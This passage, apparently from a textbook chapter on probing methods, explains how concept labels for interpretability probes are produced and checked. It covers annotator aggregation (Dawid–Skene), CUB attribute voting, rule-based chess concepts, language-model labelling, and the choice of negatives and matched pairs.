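2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate how common the concept is and what each annotator's rates are. Say a photograph has a provisional probability of 0.7 and Anna marked it 1. This adds 0.7 to her count of correct 1s and 0.3 to her count of false ones.
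3. Use the estimated rates to calculate a new probability for every input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Toloka, whose *DawidSkene* software carries out the method, calls step 2 the "M-step" and step 3 the "E-step" in its documentation. Together they make up the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

In step 3, the method can overrule a majority of annotators. The following example uses Passonneau and Carpenter's numbers. A fifth of all photographs show a yellow belly. Anna and Ben mark one photograph 1, and Chloe, who is more accurate, marks it 0. For each possible true label (1 or 0), the method multiplies the fraction of photographs with that label by each annotator's probability of giving the mark they gave if that label were correct.

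| If the belly is | How common | Anna marks 1 | Ben marks 1 | Chloe marks 0 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yellow | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.00975 |
| not yellow | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.0768 |

The probability of a yellow belly is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 0.11, so the Dawid–Skene method labels this photograph 0, while the majority vote labels it 1. The probability is low partly because yellow bellies are rare. Even if half the photographs showed one, it would be only 0.34, because Anna and Ben often see yellow where there is none, while Chloe rarely misses it.

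An annotator who marks the concept as present in 90% of photographs, regardless of what they show, has no effect on the result, because the same factor appears in both rows. An annotator who always gives the wrong label is as useful as one who is always right, provided that the method can detect that the labels are reversed. It can't do so if too many annotators reverse their labels.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to the meanings of 45 English words in context, with labels from up to 25 crowdworkers for each sentence. The method estimated the label with high certainty for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much. But the method calculates that certainty by assuming that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. If Anna and Ben both call every cream belly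 yellow, the method may well label cream bellies yellow and estimate that Chloe, who is following the guidelines, often misses yellow bellies. Only labels from outside the group would reveal the mistake.

### The birds of CUB

The CUB dataset is a standard source of labels for concepts such as "yellow belly", but it doesn't allow most of these checks. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*) collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They took the attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, answered 28 questions about each bird, such as the colour of its belly, with 15 options. The possible answers make up 312 attributes, each present or absent. The dataset's README file shows that every label comes with a rating of the worker's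 certainty and the time the worker took.

Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels are more prone to error and subjectivity than species labels. Five workers marked the position of each body part, but according to Koh and colleagues, a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds gave each attribute label. With only one label per attribute and photograph, researchers can't measure agreement between workers or take a majority vote. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) add in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* that the dataset doesn't record which worker gave which label, so researchers can't estimate individual error rates either.

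Koh and colleagues found the labels noisy. For example, some workers called the belly of a species red, while others called it rufous, a reddish brown. Since they couldn't take a vote among several people on each photograph, they took a vote across all the photographs of a species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got the label "black wings". They then dropped attributes that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left 112 of the 312.

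This looks like an ordinary majority vote, but it changes the labelling function. Let c(x) be 1 if a yellow belly is visible in photograph x. The new function is

c*(x) = 1 if c = 1 for more than half of the photographs of x's species, and 0 otherwise.

A vote among five people who label the same photograph can remove their mistakes. If each person labels a different photograph, the vote also removes any differences in their answers that come from real differences between the photographs.

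Most species in CUB have about 60 photographs. If a species has a yellow belly that is visible in 40 of its 60 photographs and hidden by leaves or water in the other 20, all 60 get a 1 for yellow belly. If only the males of another species have yellow bellies, and they appear in 25 of its 60 photographs, all 60 get a 0, including the 25 where the yellow is visible. Adding 12 more photographs of males would raise the count to 37 out of 72, a majority, and every label for the species would switch to 1, although the original photographs had not changed.

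Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions, naming hidden parts and differences of sex and age, but consider the approximation mostly true for this dataset. Their models first predict a bird's attributes and then name the species from those predictions alone, so a person can correct a wrong attribute and see whether the answer improves. In an experiment that simulated such corrections, they departed from the approximation by setting the attributes of hidden parts to 0, whatever the species-level label was. A hidden yellow belly was therefore labelled present in training but absent in the correction test.

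*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the workers' labels with the voted labels for the 112 attributes. The two matched in about 82% of cases. In about 65% of the mismatches, the worker marked the attribute as present and the vote changed it to absent. In the rest, the vote marked an attribute as present when the worker had not, as when it labelled a hidden belly yellow.

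Some of the 18% that don't match are improvements, because the workers' labels were wrong and the vote corrected them. Saralajew and colleagues nevertheless think the mismatch is mainly structural, since it falls only to about 16% when they count just the labels workers were most certain of. That rules out guessing as the main cause, but not confusion over words, since a worker can be certain that a rufous belly is red.

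Models score better with the species-level labels. Shin, Jo and colleagues give this as a reason for using them in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), though they warn that the vote that produces these labels can harm fairness in some cases. The higher scores don't show that the labels describe the photographs more accurately. Koh and colleagues' models predicted about 97% of the species-level labels correctly. If those labels differ from the workers' labels in 18% of cases, the models' predictions must differ from the workers' labels in roughly 15% or more. Some of these differences will be workers' mistakes, but a model that predicts a yellow belly when a leaf hides the belly has probably recognised the species.

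### When disagreement is not a mistake

Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method both assume that every input has one true label, so when two annotators differ, at least one of them is wrong. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty reject this assumption in "Truth Is a Lie" (2015). Their list of seven "myths" of human annotation includes the ideas that each input has a single correct label and that disagreement is a sign of poor work. They argue that people also disagree because an input is ambiguous or because the available labels overlap, and that researchers can use the pattern of disagreement to find such cases. In "The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation" (2022), Barbara Plank proposes the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, to distinguish them from errors. She argues that researchers should account for this variation when they collect data, train models and evaluate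 them.

Suppose ten annotators read the story of the woman who applies for a promotion because her rent has gone up, and six of them say it shows ambition. The majority label is 1. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and half of all stories show ambition, the Dawid–Skene calculation gives a 94% probability that the true label is 1. A reader of the finished dataset would think the label was nearly certain, although four of the ten annotators disagreed with it.

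Now suppose ten people label a photograph in which a sliver of yellow belly shows under the wing, and the guidelines say that any visible yellow counts. Six mark it 1, and four miss the sliver. The split is the same, but these four are wrong. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from the numbers alone, so they have to check whether the guidelines settle each one. They can also ask annotators for their reasons, or give them the same inputs again some weeks later. Someone who overlooked the yellow may well see it the second time, but someone who thinks that paying the rent isn't ambition will probably still think so.

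For the story, the researchers could keep the 0.6 as the label. This makes the concept well defined in a way, but changes it from "the text expresses ambition" to "the share of such annotators who would say that it does". The label then depends on whom the researchers recruit, since recruitment consultants might answer differently from monks. Ten people also give only a rough estimate of the share, with a margin of about 0.3 either way.

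Another approach is to ask each annotator how sure they are. CUB's workers could only mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and Collins and colleagues show that such marks are hard to use. A worker who is "probably" right about the shape of a beak may be sure that it isn't rounded but undecided between two other shapes. The word "probably" also doesn't correspond to a particular probability. When Collins and colleagues tried different probabilities for it in corrections to a model's attributes, the model's accuracy at naming species sometimes changed dramatically.

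The researchers therefore collected finer labels for part of CUB. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person answered all 28 questions for two photographs, for a total of 4,984 answers. For each question, participants selected the options they found plausible and dragged a bar to set a probability for each. About half of the photographs were ones that the researchers' models had consistently got wrong, so the sample is probably harder than average.

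On average, participants' low probabilities were too low and their high ones too high. The most common answers were 0 and 100, and many people left the bar at its default of 50. Some answers were also ambiguous because the options for a colour question don't exclude each other. A person who gives yellow 50 and white 50 may be unsure which colour the belly is, or may be describing a belly with both.

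Collins and colleagues judged the accuracy of the probabilities by comparing them with the original CUB labels averaged over each species, though they say these averages are not definitive. The comparison is least fair when the part of the bird being labelled is hidden. A participant who can't see the belly and sensibly spreads the probability over several colours gets a worse score than one who recognises the species and enters 100 for yellow.

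## Labels produced by rules, generated inputs and language models

Human annotators are slow and sometimes label the same input differently. A program can label a hundred thousand inputs overnight and always gives identical inputs the same label, but someone first has to write the concept as code. This is easy for "has two bishops" but impractical for a concept like "ambition". Researchers now often use a language model to label such concepts, and then have to check how often it is wrong.

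### Chess concepts computed from the board

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* labels positions using 93 scores from the chess engine Stockfish 8 and 116 concepts that the researchers programmed themselves.

AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of eight-by-eight grids of 0s and 1s, with one grid for each kind of piece on each side. One grid marks the bishops of the player about to move. That player has the "bishop pair" if one bishop stands on a dark square and another on a light square. Number the ranks and files from 1 to 8, and write b(r, k) = 1 if there is a bishop on rank r and file k. A square is dark when r + k is even, so

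c(x) = 1 if b(r, k) = 1 for some square with r + k even and for some square with r + k odd, and 0 otherwise.

Material is a numerical concept. A pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and the label is the total for the player about to move minus the opponent's total. Suppose the player about to move has a king, a queen, two bishops on squares of different colours and four pawns, and the opponent has a king, two rooks, a knight and five pawns. The bishop-pair label is 1, and the material label is (9 + 6 + 4) − (10 + 3 + 5) = +1.

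Labels produced by a rule have no noise as long as the rule's code defines the concept. Once the code exists, producing labels takes almost no effort, and other researchers can reuse it. AlphaZero's network isn't public, but Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, applied eight rules of this kind to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source network with nearly the same design. They added a set of random labels as a control, and their results closely resembled those for AlphaZero.

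The name of a concept may not identify the code that produced its labels, though. Hammersborg and Strümke describe "material advantage" as having more pieces than the opponent. In the position above, the player has eight pieces and the opponent nine, so this label is 0 even though the material difference is +1. Stockfish has another material score, in which the value of a piece changes with the phase of the game. Written descriptions can also be wrong. The list of concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes "has double pawn" as true if a file contains one or more pawns of a given colour, which would apply to any side with a pawn left. This is presumably a mistake for "two or more", but only checking the code could confirm that.

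One family of concepts in the AlphaZero study marks whether a capture on a given square happened on the next move of the game the position came from. These concepts aren't functions of the position, because two games can reach the same position and continue differently, so the same input could be labelled 1 in one game and 0 in the other.

A correctly computed label can still mislead readers who take it to measure something broader. The researchers used Stockfish's total score as one of their concepts and examined the test positions where the probe's prediction was furthest off. In 12 of these outliers, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score was, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's score can leave out such a capture because a separate search deals with exchanges. The label is therefore a correct record of Stockfish's score but a poor measure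 of who is ahead, which the probe may have predicted more accurately.

Other Stockfish scores include a judgement. "Threats", for example, depends on both whether threats exist and how serious Stockfish rates them. If a probe predicts this score poorly, the network may not compute threats, or it may weigh them differently from Stockfish. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of Stockfish 8 as the standard is arbitrary, since other engines and versions would score positions differently. Code also can't label concepts that people recognise but can't define, such as an even position that is unpleasant to play.

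### Labels from drawings and definitions

A program that generates an image can store its concept labels along with it, whereas no short program can work out from a photograph's pixels whether a bird's belly is yellow. XTRAINS, one of the datasets that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used, consists of synthetic images of simplified trains. A program that draws such an image sets each carriage's appearance before drawing it, so it can record the labels from those settings. If it draws three carriages, it can set "has three carriages" to 1 without anyone counting them.

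Labels made this way describe the program's instructions, which can differ from what is visible in the finished image. If a program places a passenger at a window and then draws smoke over the window, the label "has a passenger" is still 1 even though the smoke hides the passenger. The designer can prevent this by keeping objects apart or checking what is still visible at the end.

Concepts aren't necessarily easy to predict just because the images are simple drawings. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained linear models to predict the concepts directly from the images, and accuracy was 0.52 for XTRAINS, compared with 0.63 for the birds in CUB and 0.84 for a dataset of traffic signs. However, the networks they probed on XTRAINS were small, with between 421,000 and 561,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and each answered a single yes-or-no question about trains. Findings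 about these networks may not hold for a network with 86 million parameters trained on photographs, such as the one they probed on the ImageNet collection.

The concept labels for the traffic signs came from an ontology, a set of formal definitions from which a program can derive conclusions. The photographs show 43 types of German signs, and each already had a label for its type. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues added an ontology that draws on the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals and defines each type by its appearance. A stop sign has an octagonal shape, a red ground and a white "stop" symbol, so every photograph of one gets a 1 for "octagonal", "red ground" and "white symbol".

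Deriving the 0s takes more care than deriving the 1s. "A stop sign has a red ground" doesn't by itself imply that the sign has no blue ground. For the program to derive a 0 for "blue", the ontology must also include the rule that a sign has only one ground colour, or the researchers must decide to treat anything the ontology leaves out as absent.

With 43 definitions, the researchers can label the whole dataset for any concept in the ontology, including combinations such as "has a black bar". As with the species rule for birds, every photograph of a type gets the same labels. This is safer for signs, because manufacturers make all signs of a type to one pattern, whereas young birds differ from adults. But a red sign still gets a 1 for "red" when it is faded or covered in snow. (The Convention also allows a round stop sign, so the definition fits German roads better than it fits the treaty.)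 As with the species rule, a probe can also predict these labels by reading off the network's own answer, here the type of sign.

### Another meaning of "labelling function"

In much of machine learning, "labelling function" instead means a rough heuristic that guesses an input's label or abstains. These heuristics are used in weak supervision, which trains a model on labels that are quick to produce but imprecise. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known system for this. A user who wanted labels for "ambition" might write one heuristic that returns 1 if a text contains "promotion" and abstains otherwise, and another that returns 0 if the text mentions debts.

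A concept labelling function c defines the correct label, whereas a Snorkel labelling function is a guess at c that its author expects to be wrong fairly often. We call these guesses "heuristics" from here on.

Snorkel combines many heuristics into one probability per input and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. It estimates their accuracy without any correct labels, from how often they agree. The idea is easiest to see with three heuristics that never abstain, make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate on texts with and without the concept. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for their accuracies, and e₁ = 2a₁ − 1 for the first one's edge over guessing, and likewise for the others. Two heuristics agree when both are right or both are wrong. The share of texts on which heuristics 1 and 2 agree, minus the share on which they disagree, is therefore

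m₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) − a₁(1 − a₂) − (1 − a₁)a₂ = e₁e₂.

The researchers can measure m₁₂, m₁₃ and m₂₃ directly. If the heuristics are better than guessing, then

e₁ = √(m₁₂ m₁₃ / m₂₃).

Say heuristics 1 and 2 agree on 74% of texts, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. This gives m₁₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = 0.32 and m₂₃ = 0.24, so e₁ = 0.8 and the first heuristic is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. (Snorkel fits a statistical model to all the votes at once, including the abstentions.)

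Given these accuracies, the heuristics' votes can be combined in the same way that the Dawid–Skene method combines annotators' labels. If half of all texts have the concept, a text that the first heuristic marks 0 and the other two mark 1 has a 51% probability of having it. If the second heuristic abstains, the probability falls to 21%.

Shared mistakes are a problem here too. Suppose the first two heuristics are copies of each other, each 70% accurate, and the third is independent and 80% accurate. The copies always agree, so m₁₂ = 1, while m₁₃ and m₂₃ are both 0.24. The formula then gives e₁ = e₂ = 1, so the copies appear to be right every time, while the third, which is actually the most accurate, appears to be right only 62% of the time. Snorkel can look for heuristics that depend on each other.

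A prompt to a language model can serve as one of the heuristics. Many researchers use the prompt alone, because a language model captures the meaning of text far better than a keyword search does.

### Ambition, investigation, democracy and envy

The 2026 study *What are They Thinking?* uses the language model GPT-4o both to write texts and to label them. The researchers wanted probes that need little computation and can monitor what a language model is "thinking" about. They chose four concepts, ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and started from their definitions.

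The researchers drafted a definition of each concept and had GPT-4o write examples with and without the concept, without showing it the draft. Each researcher then labelled the examples independently, using both the draft and their own intuition. They added anything they had relied on that was missing from the draft, and removed features that turned out not to matter. They reached the final wording after two or three rounds. They defined ambition as a character's desire to achieve a goal, a result or a higher status through effort, skill or courage. The woman who applies for a promotion because her rent has gone up probably counts as ambitious, because the definition covers what she wants and how she pursues it, but not her reasons.

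The sentence structures came from passages of one to three sentences in English books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. GPT-4o filtered out passages that were incomplete, contained stray words or numbers, or weren't about people. The remaining 30,000 can serve as templates for any concept about people.

The researchers had GPT-4o write a pair of texts from each template. In one prompt, they asked it to imitate the template's word order and make the concept obvious. In another, they asked it to imitate the same template with content unrelated to the concept. One template reads *"I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision.* The text with ambition became *"I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently.* The text without it became *"I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.* They changed the setting every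 five examples, from the workplace to sports, politics, music and so on. They also dropped pairs in which either text named the concept or a close synonym, so "ambitious" and "aspire" don't occur in the ambition data.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) label each text by the instruction that produced it, as with the drawing of a train, in *AxBench*, a benchmark for methods of detecting concepts in language models and steering the models with them. But a language model, unlike a drawing program, sometimes doesn't carry out its instructions. The Toronto researchers therefore had GPT-4o read every text again, with a prompt that gave the definition and asked for a 1 or a 0. They revised this prompt until GPT-4o's answers matched the hand labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples per concept.

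Finally, they kept a pair only if its two texts had received opposite labels. This makes exactly half the dataset positive. It also means that every template occurs once among the positives and once among the negatives, so a probe can't do well by recognising sentence structure alone.

| Concept | Texts in the dataset | Hand-labelled texts in the check | GPT-4o's accuracy in the check | Probe's accuracy (Llama-3-8B, layer 15) |
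| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambition | 11,854 | 360 | 98% | 91% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 500 | 92% | 90% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 600 | 92% | 96% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 471 | 93% | 95% |

The probes in the last column are linear and use the activations at the last token of each text. The pattern was similar in all seven open models the researchers tested. Even in the smallest, with half a billion parameters, the probes at layer 15 scored between 89% and 95%. When the researchers shuffled the labels or scrambled the model's input for the training data, accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50%. These controls rule out a probe that succeeds whatever the labels are, but a probe could pass them by detecting any property that consistently separates the positives from the negatives.

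### How good the labels are

Four annotators labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy, and could mark a text as borderline. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.75 for both concepts. The researchers kept only the texts with a confident majority, which left 360 for ambition and 471 for envy. GPT-4o's scores of 98% and 93% cover only these easier texts. If it had matched the majority on half of the dropped texts, its scores on the full sets would have been about 94% for ambition and a little over 90% for envy.

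A single annotator labelled all the texts for the concepts "investigation" and "democracy", so it is unknown how often another person would have agreed. The researchers also tuned the prompt on the same examples they used to measure its accuracy, which usually overstates accuracy. The effect is probably small here, since the final prompt is three sentences long and only the name and definition change between concepts.

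*What are They Thinking?* lists several limits of its own study. Students rather than language experts labelled the examples, some of which were quite subjective. The training and test texts come from the same model and the same prompts, so accuracy on the test texts may not carry over to texts from other sources. The researchers read samples to see whether GPT-4o had followed the templates, but they did not check this systematically, and they acknowledge that subtler patterns may still reveal the label. Results may also differ for other concepts.

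Another limit is that the prompts required positives that made the concept obvious and negatives that were irrelevant to it and did not even show its opposite. This excludes most of the cases that make ambition hard to label, such as someone who dreams of promotion but does nothing about it. Some pairs were still difficult. For democracy, one positive example states that residents have every right "to be heard", while the negative from the same template states that they have every right "to express concern". AxBench, by contrast, deliberately includes negatives that use a word associated with the concept in an unrelated sense.

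### What averaged words can do

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its input embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. In the Toronto study, a probe that used only the last token's input embedding scored close to 50%, as expected, since the last token is often a full stop. But when the researchers averaged the input embeddings of all the tokens in a text, the probe for ambition in Llama-3-8B reached 87%.

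An average doesn't depend on word order, and no layer of the model has yet related one word to another, so the 87% comes from which words a text contains. Last-token probes on the model's layers reach about 92%, so most of the gain over chance is available without any processing by those layers. The templates control sentence structure but not vocabulary. *What are They Thinking?* prints six pairs for ambition, in which two of the positives mention a startup and two of the negatives mention photo albums. Six pairs are far too few to establish a pattern, but a probe could use clues of this kind.

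This makes the probe's 91% weak evidence that the network infers anything about a character's desires. The labels can still be correct, since people who write about ambition do use words like "milestone" and "excel", and a model that represents ambition may rely on them too.

The researchers reply with a second experiment, for which GPT-4o wrote 50 stories per concept. Each story has 32 sentences, and the concept appears only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. The researchers ran the probes after every word. When the probes used last-token activations, their average output for the concept of ambition rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below that level elsewhere. This pattern disappeared when the probes used the running average of all activations so far. The researchers conclude that the model does more than register which words occur.

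The first half of that result is good evidence that the last-token probes respond to the right sentences, but the second half is less informative because of how the running average is computed. By the end of the first linking sentence, ten of the eleven sentences in the average lack the concept, so the average would hardly change even if the linking sentence's words strongly indicated the concept. Averaging the input embeddings over the current sentence alone would be a fairer test of what word choice can explain.

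### Comparisons with people's labels

Newer language models are better at reading text than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but their labels still need checking for each concept. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies with 18 language models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, the labels led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three. A labeller that is right most of the time can still lead to wrong conclusions if it makes more mistakes on one of the groups being compared. In a probing study, those groups might be texts about men and women, or two layers of a network.

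For images, the labeller is usually a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. CLIP, an early and widely used example from OpenAI, scores how well a caption fits an image. To label "yellow belly", researchers can compare the scores for "a bird with a yellow belly" and "a bird with a white belly", or ask a newer model whether the bird has a yellow belly. Debole and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested concept bottleneck models that learn from such labels instead of experts' annotations. On some tasks, the vision-language labels differed considerably from the experts'. They also found that a model's accuracy on the concepts was only loosely related to other measures of how good the concepts were.

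Another way to test a labeller is to alter the image and check whether the output changes as it should. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) did this with photographs of the retina, comparing MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, with a vision-language model that describes what it detects. MedSAM was better at locating the structures. The vision-language model did better on one test for blood vessels and was more stable under some kinds of image defects. Tests like these can expose a labeller that reacts to the wrong part of the image, but the labels from one that passes can still differ from an ophthalmologist's judgement of what counts as a lesion.

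### When labeller and network share their mistakes

Unlike a chess rule, a language model used as a labeller may make the same mistakes as the model being studied. GPT-4o and Llama, for example, learned from much the same kind of text. Suppose GPT-4o labels every mention of a promotion as ambition, and Llama's activations group the same texts together. The probe will score well and the researchers will report that Llama represents ambition, even though both models have only grouped texts about careers.

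Label errors normally lower a probe's score. If 8% of the labels are wrong at random, a probe that detects the human concept perfectly matches only 92% of the labels. But if the network makes the same errors as the labeller, a probe that reproduces all of those errors matches 100%. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest score will then choose the layer that best matches the labeller over the one that best matches human judgement.

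There is evidence that language models share mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Choosing a labeller from another company, as the Toronto researchers did, therefore only partly protects against shared errors.

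Given this, their figures for democracy look suspicious. GPT-4o's labels matched the annotator's 92% of the time, and the probe matched GPT-4o's labels 96% of the time. If 8% of the test labels were wrong, the probe must have reproduced at least half of those mistakes, because it disagreed with only 4% of the labels in total.

A more innocent explanation is that the researchers hand-labelled their examples to tune the prompt, before they could apply the filter for opposite labels, which removes many errors. If GPT-4o wrote every text as instructed and then mislabelled 8% of them independently, a single mistake in a pair would give both texts the same label, and the filter would drop the pair. Only pairs with two mistakes would get through, and fewer than 1% of the remaining labels would be wrong. But GPT-4o both writes and labels the texts using the same definition, so its mistakes may not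 be independent. If it misinterprets ambition, it may write a text that isn't ambitious and label it 1, and the filter would miss the error.

Researchers usually answer the charge of circularity by comparing the labels with human reference labels, as *What are They Thinking?* does. This provides an independent check on the labels, because the annotators didn't learn the concept from GPT-4o. Testing the probe against the human labels too would be more direct, especially on the texts where GPT-4o and the annotators disagree. If the probe agrees with GPT-4o on most of those texts, it is reproducing GPT-4o's mistakes.

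There may be too few such texts to tell, since an accuracy of 98% on 360 texts leaves about seven disagreements, and 93% on 471 leaves about 33. The researchers had also removed the texts on which people were unsure, where a model's tendencies are most likely to determine the label. The annotators weren't entirely independent of GPT-4o either, because they followed a definition developed through rounds of labelling texts that GPT-4o had written. Reference labels for human-written stories, from annotators who had never read the model's examples, would be a harder test, but these labels cost the most to collect.

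## Assembling the probe's training and test sets

Researchers' choice of inputs for the probe dataset can change the result, even when the labelling rule and the network stay the same. For example, a probe may find yellow bellies or birds depending on which photographs they select.

### From labelled inputs to a score

Researchers usually go through these steps:

1. Sample inputs from the domain that the labelling rule covers.
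2. Run each input through the probed model and record the activations at the chosen layer and, for text, at the chosen token.
3. Pair each list of activations with the input's label.
4. Balance the classes, usually by dropping inputs from the larger class until both are the same size.
5. Split the pairs into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
6. Train the probe on the first, use the second to choose settings, and measure accuracy on the third.

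Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, built a typical dataset for the concept "snake". Their network was trained on a tenth of ImageNet, in which 17 of the 1,000 classes are kinds of snake. They took every snake photograph in that tenth and an equal number of random photographs of other things, giving 4,374 photographs for training the probes and 170 for testing them. For their second concept, a finely patterned region next to a smooth one, they had only 362 photographs for training and 20 for testing. With 20 test photographs, accuracy changes in steps of five percentage points. When the researchers retrained a network without its most influential images, the probe for this concept got exactly the same score as before, which they attributed to the small set.

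De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) point out in *Concept Probing* that the choice of layer in step 2 matters a great deal. They propose choosing it by how informative and regular its activations are with respect to the concept. Many researchers try every layer and keep the best, which is fine if they choose on the validation set. Suppose instead that they compare probes at 20 layers on the same 100 test inputs, and that each probe would be right 80% of the time on new inputs. Each measured accuracy is typically off by about four points, so the best of the 20 could easily score 85% or more by luck.

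### What the negatives rule out

Suppose the positives are photographs of birds with a visible yellow belly. The table compares four sets of negatives, each as large as the set of positives. It shows how four imaginary detectors, each responding perfectly to a single property, would score.

| Negatives | Detects any bird | Detects any yellow | Detects a yellow belly | Detects an unedited photograph |
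| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random photographs of anything | 99% | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| Random birds without a yellow belly | 50% | 85% | 100% | 50% |
| Birds with yellow on the head or back but not the belly | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| The positives again, with the belly recoloured white | 50% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

(The invented figures assume that 2% of random photographs show a bird and 10% show something yellow. They also assume that yellow appears elsewhere in the picture for 30% of the random birds and 40% of the recoloured ones.)

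If the negatives for "yellow belly" are random photographs, a probe can score 99% without any information about bellies. Birds with yellow only on other parts of the body are much harder negatives, because the probe has to use the yellow's location. But if every negative has yellow on its head or back and few positives do, the probe can learn to predict 0 from yellow on the back. Mixing several kinds of negatives rules out more of these shortcuts, and measuring accuracy separately on each kind shows which ones remain.

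Konz and colleagues' snake probes may illustrate the problem with random negatives. The researchers restricted the probes to a few units and ranked the network's training images by their influence on the probes' predictions. Almost all the images at either end of the ranking had a honeycomb-like texture, similar to snake scales. Few random photographs have such a texture, so the texture alone could be enough to tell the two classes apart. The researchers suspected that a probe for their second concept might simply detect edges, so they also trained probes to distinguish that concept from ordinary object boundaries.

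Randomly chosen negatives can contain the concept. If a share p of them do, even a perfect detector has a measured accuracy of 1 − p/2 on a balanced test set. In CUB, workers marked a yellow belly in 1,692 of the 11,788 photographs, or 14%, so using unchecked random photographs as negatives would limit a perfect detector to about 93%.

This may partly explain the results in Nicolson, Schut and colleagues' *Explaining Explainability* (2024), which uses photographs of skin lesions. Experts had labelled each clinical sign, such as streaks, as regular, irregular or absent. The probes for these signs reached only 50–65% accuracy with random images as negatives, and 60–75% with images labelled "absent". But a probe for "irregular streaks" trained on irregular and absent cases has no regular streaks in its training data, so it may have learned to detect streaks of any kind.

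### The direction depends on the contrast

The choice of negatives affects the concept vector too. This is easiest to see when researchers compute the vector as a difference between two averages,

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average of the positives' activations and μ⁻ that of the negatives'. Suppose, to simplify, that a bird in the picture adds a fixed list of numbers b to the activations and a yellow belly adds another, y. Against random photographs, v is roughly b + y. Against other birds, b cancels out and v is roughly y, plus anything else that yellow-bellied birds tend to have in common.

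*ConEx* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, uses this formula and takes its negatives from examples of the other concepts on its list, using as many negatives as positives. Adding a concept to the list can therefore change the vectors of all the others. Each vector in *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) contrasts two particular concepts, and the paper describes it as representing the relationship between them. There is no reason to expect a vector for "yellow belly" against "red belly", for example, to separate yellow from white. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a vector can depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of non-concept examples.

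Using more random negatives makes the vector more stable, but what it converges to still depends on the collection the negatives come from. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) kept the positives fixed and repeatedly drew between 10 and 300 random negatives, for networks that process images, tables, text, or images and text together. The variance of the vector fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of negatives.

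Kim and colleagues use the vector to compute a score, which is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the vector raises the network's output for that class. For some images the step has almost no effect, so tiny changes in the vector can move them in or out of the count. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, however, the variance of this score stopped falling as N grew. They recommend averaging the score over several moderately sized sets of random examples instead of using a single large one.

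### Pairs that differ only in the concept

In a matched pair, the two inputs are the same except for the concept. One is labelled 1 and the other 0, so nothing they share can help the probe. Researchers can make such pairs from photographs of birds by recolouring the belly. The probe can then score 100% by detecting the editing, as the last row of the table shows. To prevent this, researchers can edit both members of each pair, for example by repainting the yellow belly in a slightly different yellow. The 80% in the same row is harder to get rid of, because the belly is the only yellow thing in the picture in most of these pairs, so "any yellow" and "yellow belly" change together.

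Texts are harder to match because their meaning can't change without the words changing. "She applied for the promotion because she wanted to run the department" and "She applied for the promotion because her manager told her to" are a good pair for ambition, but the word "wanted" appears only in the first. If many pairs express ambition this way, the probe can learn to detect "wanted" instead of ambition. The template pairs in *What are They Thinking?* have the same weakness.

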